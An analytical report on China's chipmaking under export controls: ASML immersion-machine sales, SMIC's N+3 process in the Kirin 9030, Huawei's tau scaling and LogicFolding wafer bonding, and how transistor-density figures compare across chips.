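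The Dutch government extended its own licensing requirement to that model in September 2024. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* describes this as the Netherlands taking back control of the matter. The government can still approve individual deliveries under the requirement, according to *Großeinkauf* (2026) from the German technology news site WinFuture.

In December 2024 the United States extended its direct product rule to more equipment made abroad, but exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so ASML could keep supplying many companies that American firms could not. The House committee found that ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list. The three large American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to such companies. The committee did not accuse any of the four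 toolmakers of breaking the law.

ASML can also do basic servicing on the machines it has already delivered, but the rules do not allow upgrades that would substantially improve performance, Tom's Hardware reports. Chinese factories have made some improvements without ASML. *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, cites a Financial Times report that the factories were upgrading old ASML machines to make 7 nm chips.

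### How many machines China bought

Chinese companies bought chipmaking machines after export restrictions were announced but before they took effect. In the third quarter of 2023, China accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's revenue, according to SemiWiki. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, said the purchases were large enough to show up in Dutch export statistics.

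The best sales figures are those the House committee obtained from ASML. China bought 26 per cent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024, or about 90 of the 129 sold worldwide that year. As the rules changed between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero, while orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

Only outside estimates exist for the whole fleet. According to WinFuture, the Centre for Technology & Statecraft counted 343 immersion machines delivered to China since 2012, including 270 NXT:1980i machines and 28 newer models. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous lithography engineer, puts the number in operation at about 350, though that figure may be based on the same count.

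The Centre also estimated that China bought 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion. The 2024 number matches ASML's data. The 2025 number is less certain, because ASML's published accounts cannot confirm it and China's share of its sales fell from 41 to 33 per cent that year. If it is right, Dutch licensing barely reduced the trade, since almost all 89 machines would have needed a licence.

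The number of advanced chips these machines could make is harder to estimate. The American Enterprise Institute estimated that the 90 machines from 2024 could support "several million" 7 nm-class wafers. In its calculation, a machine that prints 275 wafers an hour without stopping makes 2.4 million passes a year, so 90 machines make 216 million. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which require two to four exposures, so each wafer needs roughly 92 to 116 passes. Those inputs give about two million wafers a year. The total would be higher if cheaper machines printed the coarse layers, and lower after accounting for maintenance.

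According to Gregory Allen, SMIC actually made only a few hundred thousand 7 nm wafers a year. Many of the machines went to factories that make memory or older kinds of chips, at least officially. The size of the fleet indicates how much China could expand advanced production if it moved those machines over and obtained everything else an advanced factory needs.

### What the Kirin 9030 revealed

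TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) showed on 11 December 2025 that SMIC had made the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 phones, with N+3, a further development of its 7 nm-class process. Before laboratories examined the chip, observers had guessed that SMIC used a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. The chip was "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm chips of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology", which is compatible with the earlier finding about dimensions.

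TechInsights sells its detailed measurements, but SemiAnalysis published its own in June 2026 in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Its laboratory cut thin slices through the Kirin 9030 Pro, some across the fins and some across the gates, and photographed them with an electron microscope. It did the same with MediaTek's Helio G99, which TSMC makes on N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. The processes used for both chips grew out of 7 nm technology, but TSMC could buy any equipment it wanted.

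| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Lowest metal layer, pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Main layer between cells, pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Density, MTr/mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Several N+2 figures in the table are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report. The N+2 density is also based on the assumption that N+2 cells are as many gate pitches wide as N+3 cells.

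The densities use the Bohr metric, which gives 60 per cent of the weight to a simple logic gate and 40 per cent to a flip-flop, a larger cell that stores one bit. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so SMIC's 5 per cent lead comes entirely from its shorter cells. The ratio of the cell heights, 240 to 228, is 1.053, and multiplying N6's density of 107.7 by that ratio gives 113.4 for N+3. The lead is no larger than the difference between two published density estimates for TSMC's original 7 nm process.

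SMIC shortened the cell partly by placing the electrical contact directly above the working part of the gate instead of beside it. N6 does not do this. Both processes also save space by using only two fins per transistor and a narrow gap between neighbouring cells.

Immersion machines can produce N+3's dimensions. The fourth to sixth wiring layers above the lowest have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, which a single exposure can print. The layers just above the lowest have pitches of 38, 40 and 44 nm, which double patterning can produce. Only the lowest layer, at 32.5 nm, and the fins, at about 32 nm, need quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner inferred that the fins started as a printed pattern with a pitch of 128 nm, which two rounds of halving reduced to 32 nm.

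The microscope images also show how difficult this is. Lines in the lowest layer alternate between widths of 21.5 and 24 nm, an unevenness that self-aligned patterning tends to leave, and their trenches narrow noticeably towards the bottom. TSMC's N6 process needs no quadruple patterning for its metal layers. SMIC's fins, however, are better shaped than TSMC's, with a height 9.5 times their width compared with 7.8 times. That should give better control over the current, though tall, thin fins are harder to make and the measurements come from only a few slices.

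Huawei used the extra density to fit more into a chip of about 140 mm², almost the same size as its predecessor. It added a processor core, raised the number of graphics units from four to six and enlarged the fast on-chip memory. The memory cells shrank by about 19 per cent, partly because N+2's cells had been unusually large.

### Why a finer pitch than Intel's is not a better process

The 32.5 nm pitch attracted attention because it is finer than the 36 nm that Intel uses in its Panther Lake processors, the first made on its new 18A process. The comparison is accurate but covers only the lowest metal layer, which holds short wires inside a single cell. Connections between cells run through the layers above, where N+3's pitches are 38 nm or more. If those layers are full, a designer cannot use the space that a finer bottom layer saves.

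Intel also has less need for fine wires on that layer. In most chips, power wires and signal wires compete for space, but 18A moves the power supply to the back of the wafer and leaves the front for signals. Intel could reduce the wire spacing to 32 nm on 18A, but Panther Lake relies heavily on larger, faster cells that do not need such close spacing. With its dense cells, 18A holds about 60 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than N+3, even though its lowest wires are further apart.

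### Speed and power

N+3 does best on density. Using benchmark results from independent testers, Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Apple's small, low-power cores did 20 per cent more integer work than Huawei's fastest core. Apple's core drew 1 W and Huawei's drew 4.5 W, so Apple's did more than five times as much work per watt.

Apple's large cores are also much faster than Huawei's. The large core of the M1, which TSMC made on its 5 nm process in 2020, is 57 per cent faster than Huawei's at about the same power. The large core of the recent M5 is 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's.

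SMIC's process accounts for only part of this. The M1's core does 35 per cent more work in each clock cycle, so its higher clock speed explains only about 16 per cent. Work per cycle depends on core design, which Apple has refined for many years. But the two causes overlap, because a denser process gives designers more transistors for wide cores and large memories. The figures imply that the M5's clock speed is about 70 per cent higher than Huawei's, which Huawei would struggle to match on N+3 with any design.

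Huawei's graphics improved most, by 70 to 79 per cent over the previous chip in two tests. The newest processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek are still 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast. Overall, the Kirin 9030 Pro performs like an Android flagship from about three years earlier. TSMC uses its comparable N6 process to make the Helio G99, a chip for phones that cost about $100.

### What N+3 costs to make

SMIC does not publish its yields, so every figure is an outside estimate. The most specific comes from the American Enterprise Institute, which estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. It is unclear which process this describes, because the institute also says SMIC is still developing its 5 nm process, and both laboratories found that SMIC's best phone chip falls short of the 5 nm class.

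The two numbers are also consistent only if the extra cost is per wafer. If SMIC's wafer cost 45 per cent more than TSMC's, and a fifth of SMIC's chips worked compared with four-fifths of TSMC's, a working SMIC chip would cost almost six times as much as a TSMC one.

The estimate also does not specify the chip's size, so it could describe a process that is merely expensive or one that is almost useless for AI. If 20 per cent refers to an AI processor of 600 mm², Murphy's model implies that about 65 per cent of phone chips the size of the Kirin 9030 would work at the same defect rate, which would be a reasonable business. If it refers to the phone chip, only about 1.5 per cent of the AI processors would work, not counting partly faulty ones that could be repaired or sold.

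There is better evidence that multi-patterning takes up machine time. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. The House committee also judged that production on the NXT:1980i appeared to be less efficient and have lower yields, and that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little since 2020.

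SMIC has still made money. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity. These figures cover the whole company, including its large business in older chips, so they don't show whether N+3 is profitable. But they suggest that SMIC can afford a costly process, especially as customers cut off from TSMC have few alternatives.

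According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. Rules that name individual companies will be less effective if several factories can run the same process.

### How much further immersion machines can go

Ahmad and Wagner also outlined two possible successors to N+3, neither of which SMIC has announced. Their density estimates for both follow directly from the dimensions they assumed.

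N+4's assumed gate pitch of 54 nm and cell height of 198 nm would give it a density of 137.8 million transistors per mm², about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process. SMIC would have to remove one of the five wires that run through each cell and tighten the wire pitch of the main layer between cells to about 35 nm. That layer, and possibly the one below it, would then also need quadruple patterning. Each change is plausible, but together they make N+4 a harder step than N+3 was. If SMIC succeeds, it will match the density of the chips Huawei was buying from TSMC in 2020.

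N+5 would have a gate pitch of 53 nm and a cell height of 170 nm, giving a density of 163.6 MTr/mm², close to that of Intel's 18A when it uses its larger, faster cells. The gain would come mostly from moving power delivery and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. SMIC could then space out some of the wiring on the front, but it would have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on both sides. Shrinking the gate pitch further would add little, since even factories with EUV have found 48 nm to be the practical limit.

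SMIC has advanced further with immersion machines than many observers thought possible, but experts cited in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubt that further steps would be worth the cost. Ahmad and Wagner expect Huawei to gain density after N+5 mainly by stacking circuits, though they do not accept that Huawei's figures for stacked chips are comparable with those for ordinary chips.

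## May 2026: what Huawei announced and how LogicFolding works

Huawei began stacking circuits without waiting for another SMIC process. In a keynote at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems in Shanghai on 25 May 2026, He Tingbo, who leads the company's semiconductor business, presented a phone processor with its circuits on two layers of silicon. Huawei (2026) promised to launch the chip that autumn, as a first step towards its 1.4 nm-class density target for 2031.

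Most of the engineering detail comes from He Tingbo's paper *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), which appeared the same day on ChinaXiv, the preprint server of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A second version with more test data followed on 3 July. Some of the paper's claims are much firmer than others. Huawei had built and measured the 2026 processor, which it called Kirin 2026, and had test chips of the 2027 model. The 2028 and 2029 models existed only as designs, and the figures for 2031 are targets.

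### Tau scaling

He Tingbo proposes to measure progress in chips by time instead of size. Smaller transistors made computers better, she argues, because they switched faster and signals had a shorter distance to travel. If delay is what matters, a company that cannot shrink its transistors can reduce it in other ways. Huawei had a pressing reason to look for them: "Geometric scaling plateaued for us six years ago," she said in the keynote, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026).

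Engineers use τ (tau) for the time constant of a circuit, which is the circuit's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. He Tingbo extends the term to delay at four levels. The rough timescales in the table come from *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Global Semi Research, 2026).

| Level | What takes time | Rough scale | Ways to cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Switching on or off | Picoseconds | Strained silicon, better gate materials |
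| Circuit | Sending a signal along a wire | Nanoseconds | Shorter wires, including LogicFolding |
| Chip | Computing and fetching data from memory | Microseconds | Processor design, faster on-chip memory |
| System | Passing messages between chips | Up to seconds | Simpler network protocols, optical links |

She writes the total as τ = f(τ transistor, τ circuit, τ chip, τ system), but does not specify the function f. Nobody can therefore use the formula to calculate how much a faster transistor would speed up a data centre. She adds a rule for how fast the total should fall:

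τ of the next generation = τ of this generation ÷ α

She puts α at about 1.3 a year for phones, 1.5 for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, and up to 10 for AI, based on Huawei's production experience. This is a pace to aim for more than a law of nature. Moore's law, the observation that transistor density doubles about every two years, was not a law of nature either, but anyone could check it by counting transistors, while checking the tau rule requires first deciding which delay to measure.

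If the rule's factor is 1.3 a year, a phone chip's delay would shrink by a factor of 2.2 in three years. Huawei plans to raise the clock speed of its fastest phone core from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029, a factor of 1.29. Those three years of clock speed increases would provide about one year of the improvement the rule requires. The rest would have to come from better processor design, memory and software.

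Huawei also uses the term "tau scaling law" loosely. It said it had mass-produced 381 chips based on the law in six years, but the first folded processor came only at the end of that period. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) reports that all the Mate 90 phones have chips based on the law, yet one of those chips is the Kirin 9030, which isn't folded. LogicFolding is a specific technique that laboratories can look for inside a chip, so claims about it are much easier to test than claims about tau scaling as a whole.

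### Why wires limit clock speed

A processor works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, storage cells called flip-flops release their bits. The bits pass through logic gates and wires, and the results must reach the next flip-flops before the next tick. The slowest of these routes, called the critical path, limits how fast the clock can run.

Huawei's flat Kirin 9030 Pro runs at up to 2.75 GHz, or one clock tick every 364 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). At 3.1 GHz, the ticks are 323 picoseconds apart. To reach that speed at the same voltage, Huawei had to cut the delay on the slowest path by 41 picoseconds, or 11 per cent.

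Part of that time goes on the wires. A gate sends a signal by charging a wire up to a certain voltage. The wire's capacitance determines how much charge this takes, and its resistance determines how slowly the charge flows. A wire twice as long has twice the capacitance and twice the resistance, so its delay is four times as long:

delay of a plain wire ≈ ½ × r × c × L²

Here r and c are the resistance and capacitance per unit length, and L is the length. Making the wire 30 per cent shorter roughly halves its delay, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

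Long wires on real chips gain less, because designers have already split them up with buffers, which are small amplifiers that restore a weakened signal. If they split a wire into n equal pieces, each piece takes 1/n² of the original time, so together the pieces take 1/n of it, plus the delay that the buffers add.

Suppose a signal takes 160 picoseconds to cross a plain wire, and each buffer adds 10. The delay is shortest when the wire is split into four pieces with a buffer at the head of each, which takes 160/4 + 4 × 10 = 80 picoseconds. Making the wire 30 per cent shorter cuts the plain wire's delay by about half, to 78 picoseconds. The best choice for the buffered wire is then three pieces, which takes 78/3 + 3 × 10 = 56 picoseconds, only 30 per cent less than before. In general, the delay of a well-buffered wire is proportional to its length. The shorter wire also saves power because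 it needs three buffers instead of four.

### Folding a circuit in two

LogicFolding shortens wires by stacking parts of the same circuit. Splitting a square block of circuitry evenly across two layers halves the area it needs on each. The block's sides and typical distances across it then shrink by a factor of √2, or 29 per cent.

Huawei's figures roughly fit this geometry. He Tingbo reports that wires in a representative core became about 30 per cent shorter, which is what folding the whole core in half should achieve. According to Silicon Semiconductor, she was referring to the clock tree, the branching network that carries the clock signal to the flip-flops. Huawei gave a lower figure for ordinary wiring in a follow-up paper in September. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) puts the typical reduction at 20 per cent, with some critical paths up to 70 per cent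 shorter. The typical figure also fits the geometry. techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that the folded core covers 62.5 per cent of its former area, and shrinking a square by that proportion makes its sides 21 per cent shorter.

These reductions are large enough to explain the faster clock. If wires account for half the delay on a critical path and their delay falls by 20 per cent, the whole path becomes 10 per cent faster, close to the 11 per cent that Huawei needed. The wires' actual share is unknown, and Huawei also used a circuit that corrects the timing of the clock signal after manufacture, which by itself added more than 5 per cent to performance.

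The designer decides which gates go on which layer. On a flat chip, two gates on the same critical path may be hundreds of micrometres apart because other circuits sit between them. With LogicFolding, the designer can put one gate almost directly above the other and connect them vertically. According to Global Semi Research, the vertical route is tens of micrometres long, compared with hundreds of micrometres or even millimetres for the flat one.

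Folding does not help short wires, because the detour through the other layer would be longer than the wire. Each vertical connection also adds some resistance and capacitance. He Tingbo says folding must save more delay than the vertical connections add, and she concludes that this is now true for critical paths and memory in phone chips. Huawei therefore folded only selected paths in Kirin 2026, a design she calls "deliberately conservative".

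Memory benefits more from folding than logic does. SRAM, the fast on-chip memory, is a grid of cells with long wires running along whole rows and columns. In a one-megabit block, wiring and communication cause more than 70 per cent of the delay, according to Silicon Semiconductor. If folding halved that part of the delay, the memory could run 54 per cent faster. Huawei reports a gain of more than 40 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the processor core.

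### Joining two wafers

To connect the layers, Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon directly, copper to copper, without solder. The second version of He Tingbo's paper lists the "wafer-to-wafer" kind among its keywords, which means that the factory joins whole wafers before cutting them into chips. She does not describe the order of work, but Jason (2026), in *“Folding” the Wafer*, a blog post written with the help of AI, reconstructs the main arrangement. Together with the usual practice in hybrid bonding, it gives these steps:

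1. The factory makes two complete wafers, each with its own transistors and all its layers of wiring.
2. It polishes both top surfaces flat, so that small copper pads sit in a layer of insulator.
3. It turns one wafer over, lines it up with the other and presses them together. The insulating surfaces stick, and heat then makes the copper pads expand and fuse.
4. It grinds the back of one wafer until the silicon is very thin, and makes copper-filled holes through it. These through-silicon vias bring in power and connect the chip to the outside.
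5. It cuts the joined wafers into chips.

None of these steps needs an EUV machine. The copper pads in Kirin 2026 are 1.5 micrometres (µm) apart, about twenty times the pitch that an immersion machine can print in one exposure. The wafers have to line up to within 0.5 µm, which is 200 times looser than the 2.5 nm tolerance of SMIC's common immersion machines. The difficulty is mechanical, because wafers warp during processing and 0.5 µm is less than two millionths of the width of a 300 mm wafer.

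The spacing of the pads determines how finely a designer can divide a circuit. He Tingbo compares it with the spacing of the wires in the top metal layer, just below the pads, and calls the result the gear ratio:

gear ratio = bonding pitch ÷ top-metal pitch = 1.5 µm ÷ 0.72 µm ≈ 2.1

At a ratio of 1, every wire in the top layer could have a pad directly above it and cross to the other wafer anywhere the designer wanted. At 2, there is one pad for every two wires in each direction, which means one for every four places where a wire might cross. Some wires therefore need a detour to reach a free pad. At 10 or more, the detours would cancel most of what folding saves, so only whole blocks with few connections are worth separating. He Tingbo puts the practical limit at about 3.

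At a pitch of 1.5 µm, a square millimetre holds about 444,000 pads. TrendForce gives Kirin 2026 around 50 million pads, enough to cover 112 mm², so they probably extend over most of the chip. Only 10 to 15 per cent of them, or 5 to 7.5 million, carry signals between the layers. That is few for a processor with billions of transistors, and it fits Huawei's description of selective folding.

In wafer-to-wafer bonding, the factory cannot pick out the working chips before joining them, so yield falls when a good half is attached to a bad one. Smaller pieces of silicon have better yields, which offsets much of this loss. Under Murphy's model, if a flat chip with a yield of 62 per cent were split into two halves, each half would have a yield of 78 per cent, and about 61 per cent of the bonded pairs would work.

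Folding therefore reduces yield only slightly, as long as the total area of silicon stays the same and the bonding succeeds. In Kirin 2026 the total area grew by 25 per cent, because each of the two layers has 62.5 per cent of the original area. He Tingbo gives a yield of "~100%" thanks to spare connections, but she lists it among the requirements for bonding, so it probably describes the connections and not the finished chips.

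### What earlier stacked chips did

Chipmakers have stacked silicon for years. The table compares LogicFolding with earlier products and research. Jason collected the connection pitches of the other companies' technologies. The pitch determines the number of connections.

| Technology | What it stacks | Pitch | Connections per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory chips on each other | 10–50 µm | 400–10,000 |
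| AMD V-Cache | A memory chip and a processor chip | 9 µm | 12,000 |
| TSMC SoIC | Separate finished chips | 6 µm | 28,000 |
| Huawei Kirin 2026 | Parts of one circuit | 1.5 µm | 444,000 |
| Sony image sensors | Light sensors and their electronics | 1.4 µm | 510,000 |
| imec research, 2025 | Test wafers | 0.25 µm | 16 million |

Sony already sells image sensors with slightly finer connections, so the pitch alone is not a record. Imec, a Belgian research centre, has also shown in the laboratory that a gear ratio of 1 is possible. AMD and TSMC have much wider pitches partly because they usually attach individual chips to each other or to a wafer, which is harder to do precisely than joining two whole wafers. However, this method lets them test the chips first and discard the bad ones.

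Huawei's idea is not new either. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* calls LogicFolding a rebranding of advanced packaging. It cites earlier work at IBM and imec's "CMOS 2.0" programme, and says that ideas for stacking logic on logic have had little success in five decades, partly because of cost.

AMD's extra memory is a complete block with a limited number of connections to the processor, so engineers can design the two chips almost separately. LogicFolding instead splits a single block between layers, down to individual gates and flip-flops. Researchers are also working on a finer division, which stacks the two kinds of transistor inside a single gate. The VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) includes Samsung's stacked transistors.

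If Kirin 2026 splits logic in this way, it is probably the first mass-produced phone processor to do so. But Downing (2026) reports in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that a later teardown found mostly memory and input-output circuits in the chip's lower layer. That would put the first product closer to AMD's approach than Huawei's description implies.

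### The reported results

Huawei compared Kirin 2026 with the Kirin 9030 Pro and said both use the same generation of transistors. Where the table shows no unit, the flat chip's value is set at 100.

| Huawei's figures | Kirin 9030 Pro (flat) | Kirin 2026 (folded) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, MTr/mm² | 155 | 238 |
| Top clock speed of the fastest core | 2.75 GHz | 3.1 GHz |
| Core voltage at equal performance | 1.1 V | 0.9 V |
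| Power at equal performance | 100 | 59 |
| Core area | 100 | 62.5 |
| SRAM clock speed | 100 | over 140 |
| Clock buffers in a representative core | 100 | under 50 |

Huawei measured the clock speed and power but calculated the density from the dimensions of the cells. The increase in density is 53.5 per cent, which Huawei rounds up to 55. He Tingbo writes that a gain of this size used to take three years of shrinking transistors.

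Huawei has described the power saving in two ways that do not mean the same thing. In May, He Tingbo reported a 41 per cent gain in power efficiency. If that means 41 per cent more work per watt, the chip needs 29 per cent less power for the same work. An abstract of the July version gives "a 41% reduction in power consumption at equivalent performance", which amounts to 69 per cent more work per watt.

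The other data support the July wording. A circuit's switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 1.1 V to 0.9 V should save 33 per cent even if nothing else changes, which is already more than 29 per cent. Shorter wires and fewer buffers leave less capacitance to charge, which could account for the rest. Electronics For You's *New Chip Design Delivers Higher Performance Without Shrinking Transistors* also gives a 5.6 per cent fall in power density, which matches 59 per cent of the power in 62.5 per cent of the area.

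The shorter paths make the lower voltage possible. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, but signals with less distance to travel can still arrive before the next clock tick. A designer can use the time saved for either a faster clock or a lower voltage, so a phone cannot have the full 13 per cent gain in clock speed and the full 41 per cent saving in power at once. He Tingbo makes a similar point when she warns that tau is a law about time and not about energy.

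### The roadmap to 2031

Huawei launched Kirin 2026 on 7 September as the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone called the Mate XT 2 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). The table shows how far its successors had progressed by July. He Tingbo published the clock speeds up to 2029. The densities after 2026 and the clock speed for 2030 come from a weaker source, *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (King of Computer Media, 2026). In that headline, King of Computer Media mistakes the bonding pitch for a process node.

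| Year | Clock speed | Density, MTr/mm² | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.6 GHz | 126 | On sale, flat |
| 2024 | 2.65 GHz | 126 | On sale, flat |
| 2025 | 2.75 GHz | 155 | On sale, flat |
| 2026 | 3.1 GHz | 238 | Chips in testing |
| 2027 | 3.39 GHz | 252 | Chips in testing |
| 2028 | 3.71 GHz | 266 | Design only |
| 2029 | 4.0 GHz | 277 | Design only |
| 2030 | 4.3 GHz | 292 | Target |
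| 2031 | 5.0 GHz | over 400 | Target |

The planned clock speeds for 2027 to 2029 rise by 8 to 9 per cent a year, less than the 13 per cent of 2026 but far more than the 2 to 4 per cent of the years before. The 2027 figure has the best support, because Huawei already has the chips. Their bonding pitch is 1 µm, TrendForce reports, and Huawei plans to reach 720 nm within three years. At 720 nm, the gear ratio would be 1 if the top-metal pitch stays the same. Alignment would also have to improve, since an error of 0.5 µm is a third of today's pitch but more than two thirds of the planned one.

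The density target is much less certain. Under it, density would rise by 4 to 6 per cent a year until 2030 and then by at least 37 per cent in a single year. He Tingbo's paper is also inconsistent about the date. She expects density to approach 400 MTr/mm² or more between 2026 and 2035 in one passage, and by 2031 in another.

A third layer of circuits could produce a jump of that size. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that Huawei plans to use three or more layers over the next decade. Huawei also plans to bring LogicFolding to its Ascend AI processors around 2030. But each wafer can be joined face to face with only one other, so signals to a third wafer have to pass through silicon. Huawei's current through-silicon vias are up to 6 µm apart, so they can provide as few as one-sixteenth as many connections per square millimetre as the copper pads.

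These vias also take up space because they now run through almost all the wiring layers before they connect near the top. Huawei wants them to end at the sixth metal layer, which would free more than 30 per cent of the wiring space in the upper layers. It also needs a way to bond at lower temperatures, because adding each extra wafer heats the finished circuits below again. Each added layer also shortens the wires by less. Two layers shorten the sides of a block by 29 per cent, and a third brings the total to only 42 per cent.

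### Design software and bonding machines

Engineers cannot place billions of transistors by hand, so they rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software, which chooses a position for every cell, draws the wires and checks that each signal arrives on time. Existing programs do this for a flat chip. For LogicFolding, the software also has to decide which layer each cell goes on and optimise both layers together.

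Checking the timing also becomes harder. The two halves of a chip come from different wafers, and sometimes from different batches, so the transistors on one half may be slightly faster than those on the other. A path that crosses between them has to work for every likely combination of speeds. A signal can cause an error by arriving too early as well as too late, and slowing the clock does not fix errors from early arrival.

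He Tingbo calls suitable software "the single most important enabling investment for the next decade". Huawei has preliminary tools of its own, which were evidently good enough for selective folding. Three days after the keynote, TrendForce's *Peking Univ. Unveils EDA for Huawei LogicFolding* (2026) reported that researchers at Peking University had built a prototype tool for the new architecture. Huawei has little choice but to develop such tools in China, because the leading suppliers of EDA software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American and US rules restrict what they can sell to Huawei.

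B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, told techsoda that Huawei chose to join whole wafers partly because of export controls. Yang said the US, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control machines that attach individual chips to a wafer, while wafer-to-wafer machines, a speciality of the Austrian company EV Group, are still easier to obtain. According to Yang, two Chinese toolmakers, Naura and Piotech, can also supply equipment for a pitch of 1.5 µm, with support from a state investment fund.

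He Tingbo thanks Huawei's equipment partners without naming them, so it is unclear whose machines bonded the first Kirin chips. If Yang is right about the Chinese toolmakers, a ban on Austrian machines would probably come too late to stop two-layer chips at today's pitch. It could still slow the move to 720 nm, which requires more accurate machines than the ones Yang describes.

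## June to October 2026: the density claim and the first chips examined

Huawei's promise of 1.4 nm-class chips refers to transistor density, so anyone who knows the size of SMIC's cells can check its figures. Ahmad and Wagner published those sizes in June 2026, three weeks after the keynote. Their measurements reproduce Huawei's starting figure almost exactly. But Huawei's formula gives higher densities than the one most chip analysts use, and its later figures count the transistors on two layers of silicon but the area of only one.

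### Two densities for the same silicon

He Tingbo gives Huawei's formula in her May paper:

density = 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

Logic needs two types of transistor, and a strip of a standard cell one gate pitch wide has room for one of each. The formula assumes that every strip contains both. With N+3's measured gate pitch of 57 nm and cell height of 228 nm, it gives:

2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm) = 2 ÷ 12,996 nm² ≈ 154 million transistors per mm²

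Huawei's density figure for the flat Kirin 9030 Pro is 155, and rounding the gate pitch by half a nanometre would explain the difference. The dimensions of the older N+2 process give 126, which matches Huawei's figure for its 2023 and 2024 chips.

Real cells do not fill every strip. A NAND gate, one of the simplest pieces of logic, has four transistors in two strips and needs a third strip to separate it from its neighbour. The Bohr metric, the 60:40 average of this gate and a flip-flop, allows for such gaps. Ahmad and Wagner's results imply a flip-flop with 32 transistors in 19 strips, so the average is:

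0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19 ≈ 1.474 transistors per strip

Dividing this by the same 12,996 nm² gives their density of 113.4. Huawei's formula uses 2 transistors per strip instead of 1.474, so its results are 36 per cent higher for the same silicon. Multiplying a Huawei figure by 0.737 converts it to the Bohr metric.

Either formula works for comparing chips if the same one is used for all of them. TSMC's N6 process has a Bohr density of 107.7. Comparing that with Huawei's figure of 155, which uses the other formula, makes SMIC appear 44 per cent ahead, but its lead is 5 per cent when both are measured the same way.

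Both formulas also overstate the density of a finished chip. He Tingbo notes that the Kirin design has an area utilisation of 68 per cent. If she means the share of the area that cells cover, as engineers usually do, the logic in the flat chip has about 77 million transistors per mm², half of Huawei's figure.

### Two layers counted as one

Huawei says the folded Kirin 2026 has a density of 238, 1.54 times that of the flat chip. Both use the same generation of transistors, so the extra 54 per cent has to come from the second layer of silicon. Two full layers of N+3 would give 310, but Huawei folded only selected parts of the chip, so the second layer adds about half of what a full one would.

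A phone maker has good reason to measure density by footprint, because a chip with a smaller footprint leaves more room for the battery. But the factory has to make both layers. The folded chip has 119 million transistors per square millimetre of silicon across both layers, 23 per cent fewer than the flat one.

The table gives figures for Huawei and its rivals on both measures. Ahmad and Wagner published Bohr figures for N+3, Huawei's plans and AMD's MI450X, an AI processor. The Bohr figure for Intel follows from their finding that N+3 is 38 per cent less dense. The other conversions use the factor of 0.737.

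| Millions of transistors per mm² of footprint | Huawei's formula | Bohr metric |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro, one layer | 155 | 113 |
| Kirin 2026, two layers, partly folded | 238 | 175 |
| Intel 18A with its dense cells, one layer | about 250 | 183 |
| Huawei's plan for 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| Two full layers of N+3 | 310 | 227 |
| Huawei's target for 2031 | over 400 | 295 |
| AMD MI450X, two layers | about 625 | 460 |

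Two layers of SMIC's silicon, folded with Huawei's current method, therefore still hold slightly fewer transistors per square millimetre than one layer of Intel's.

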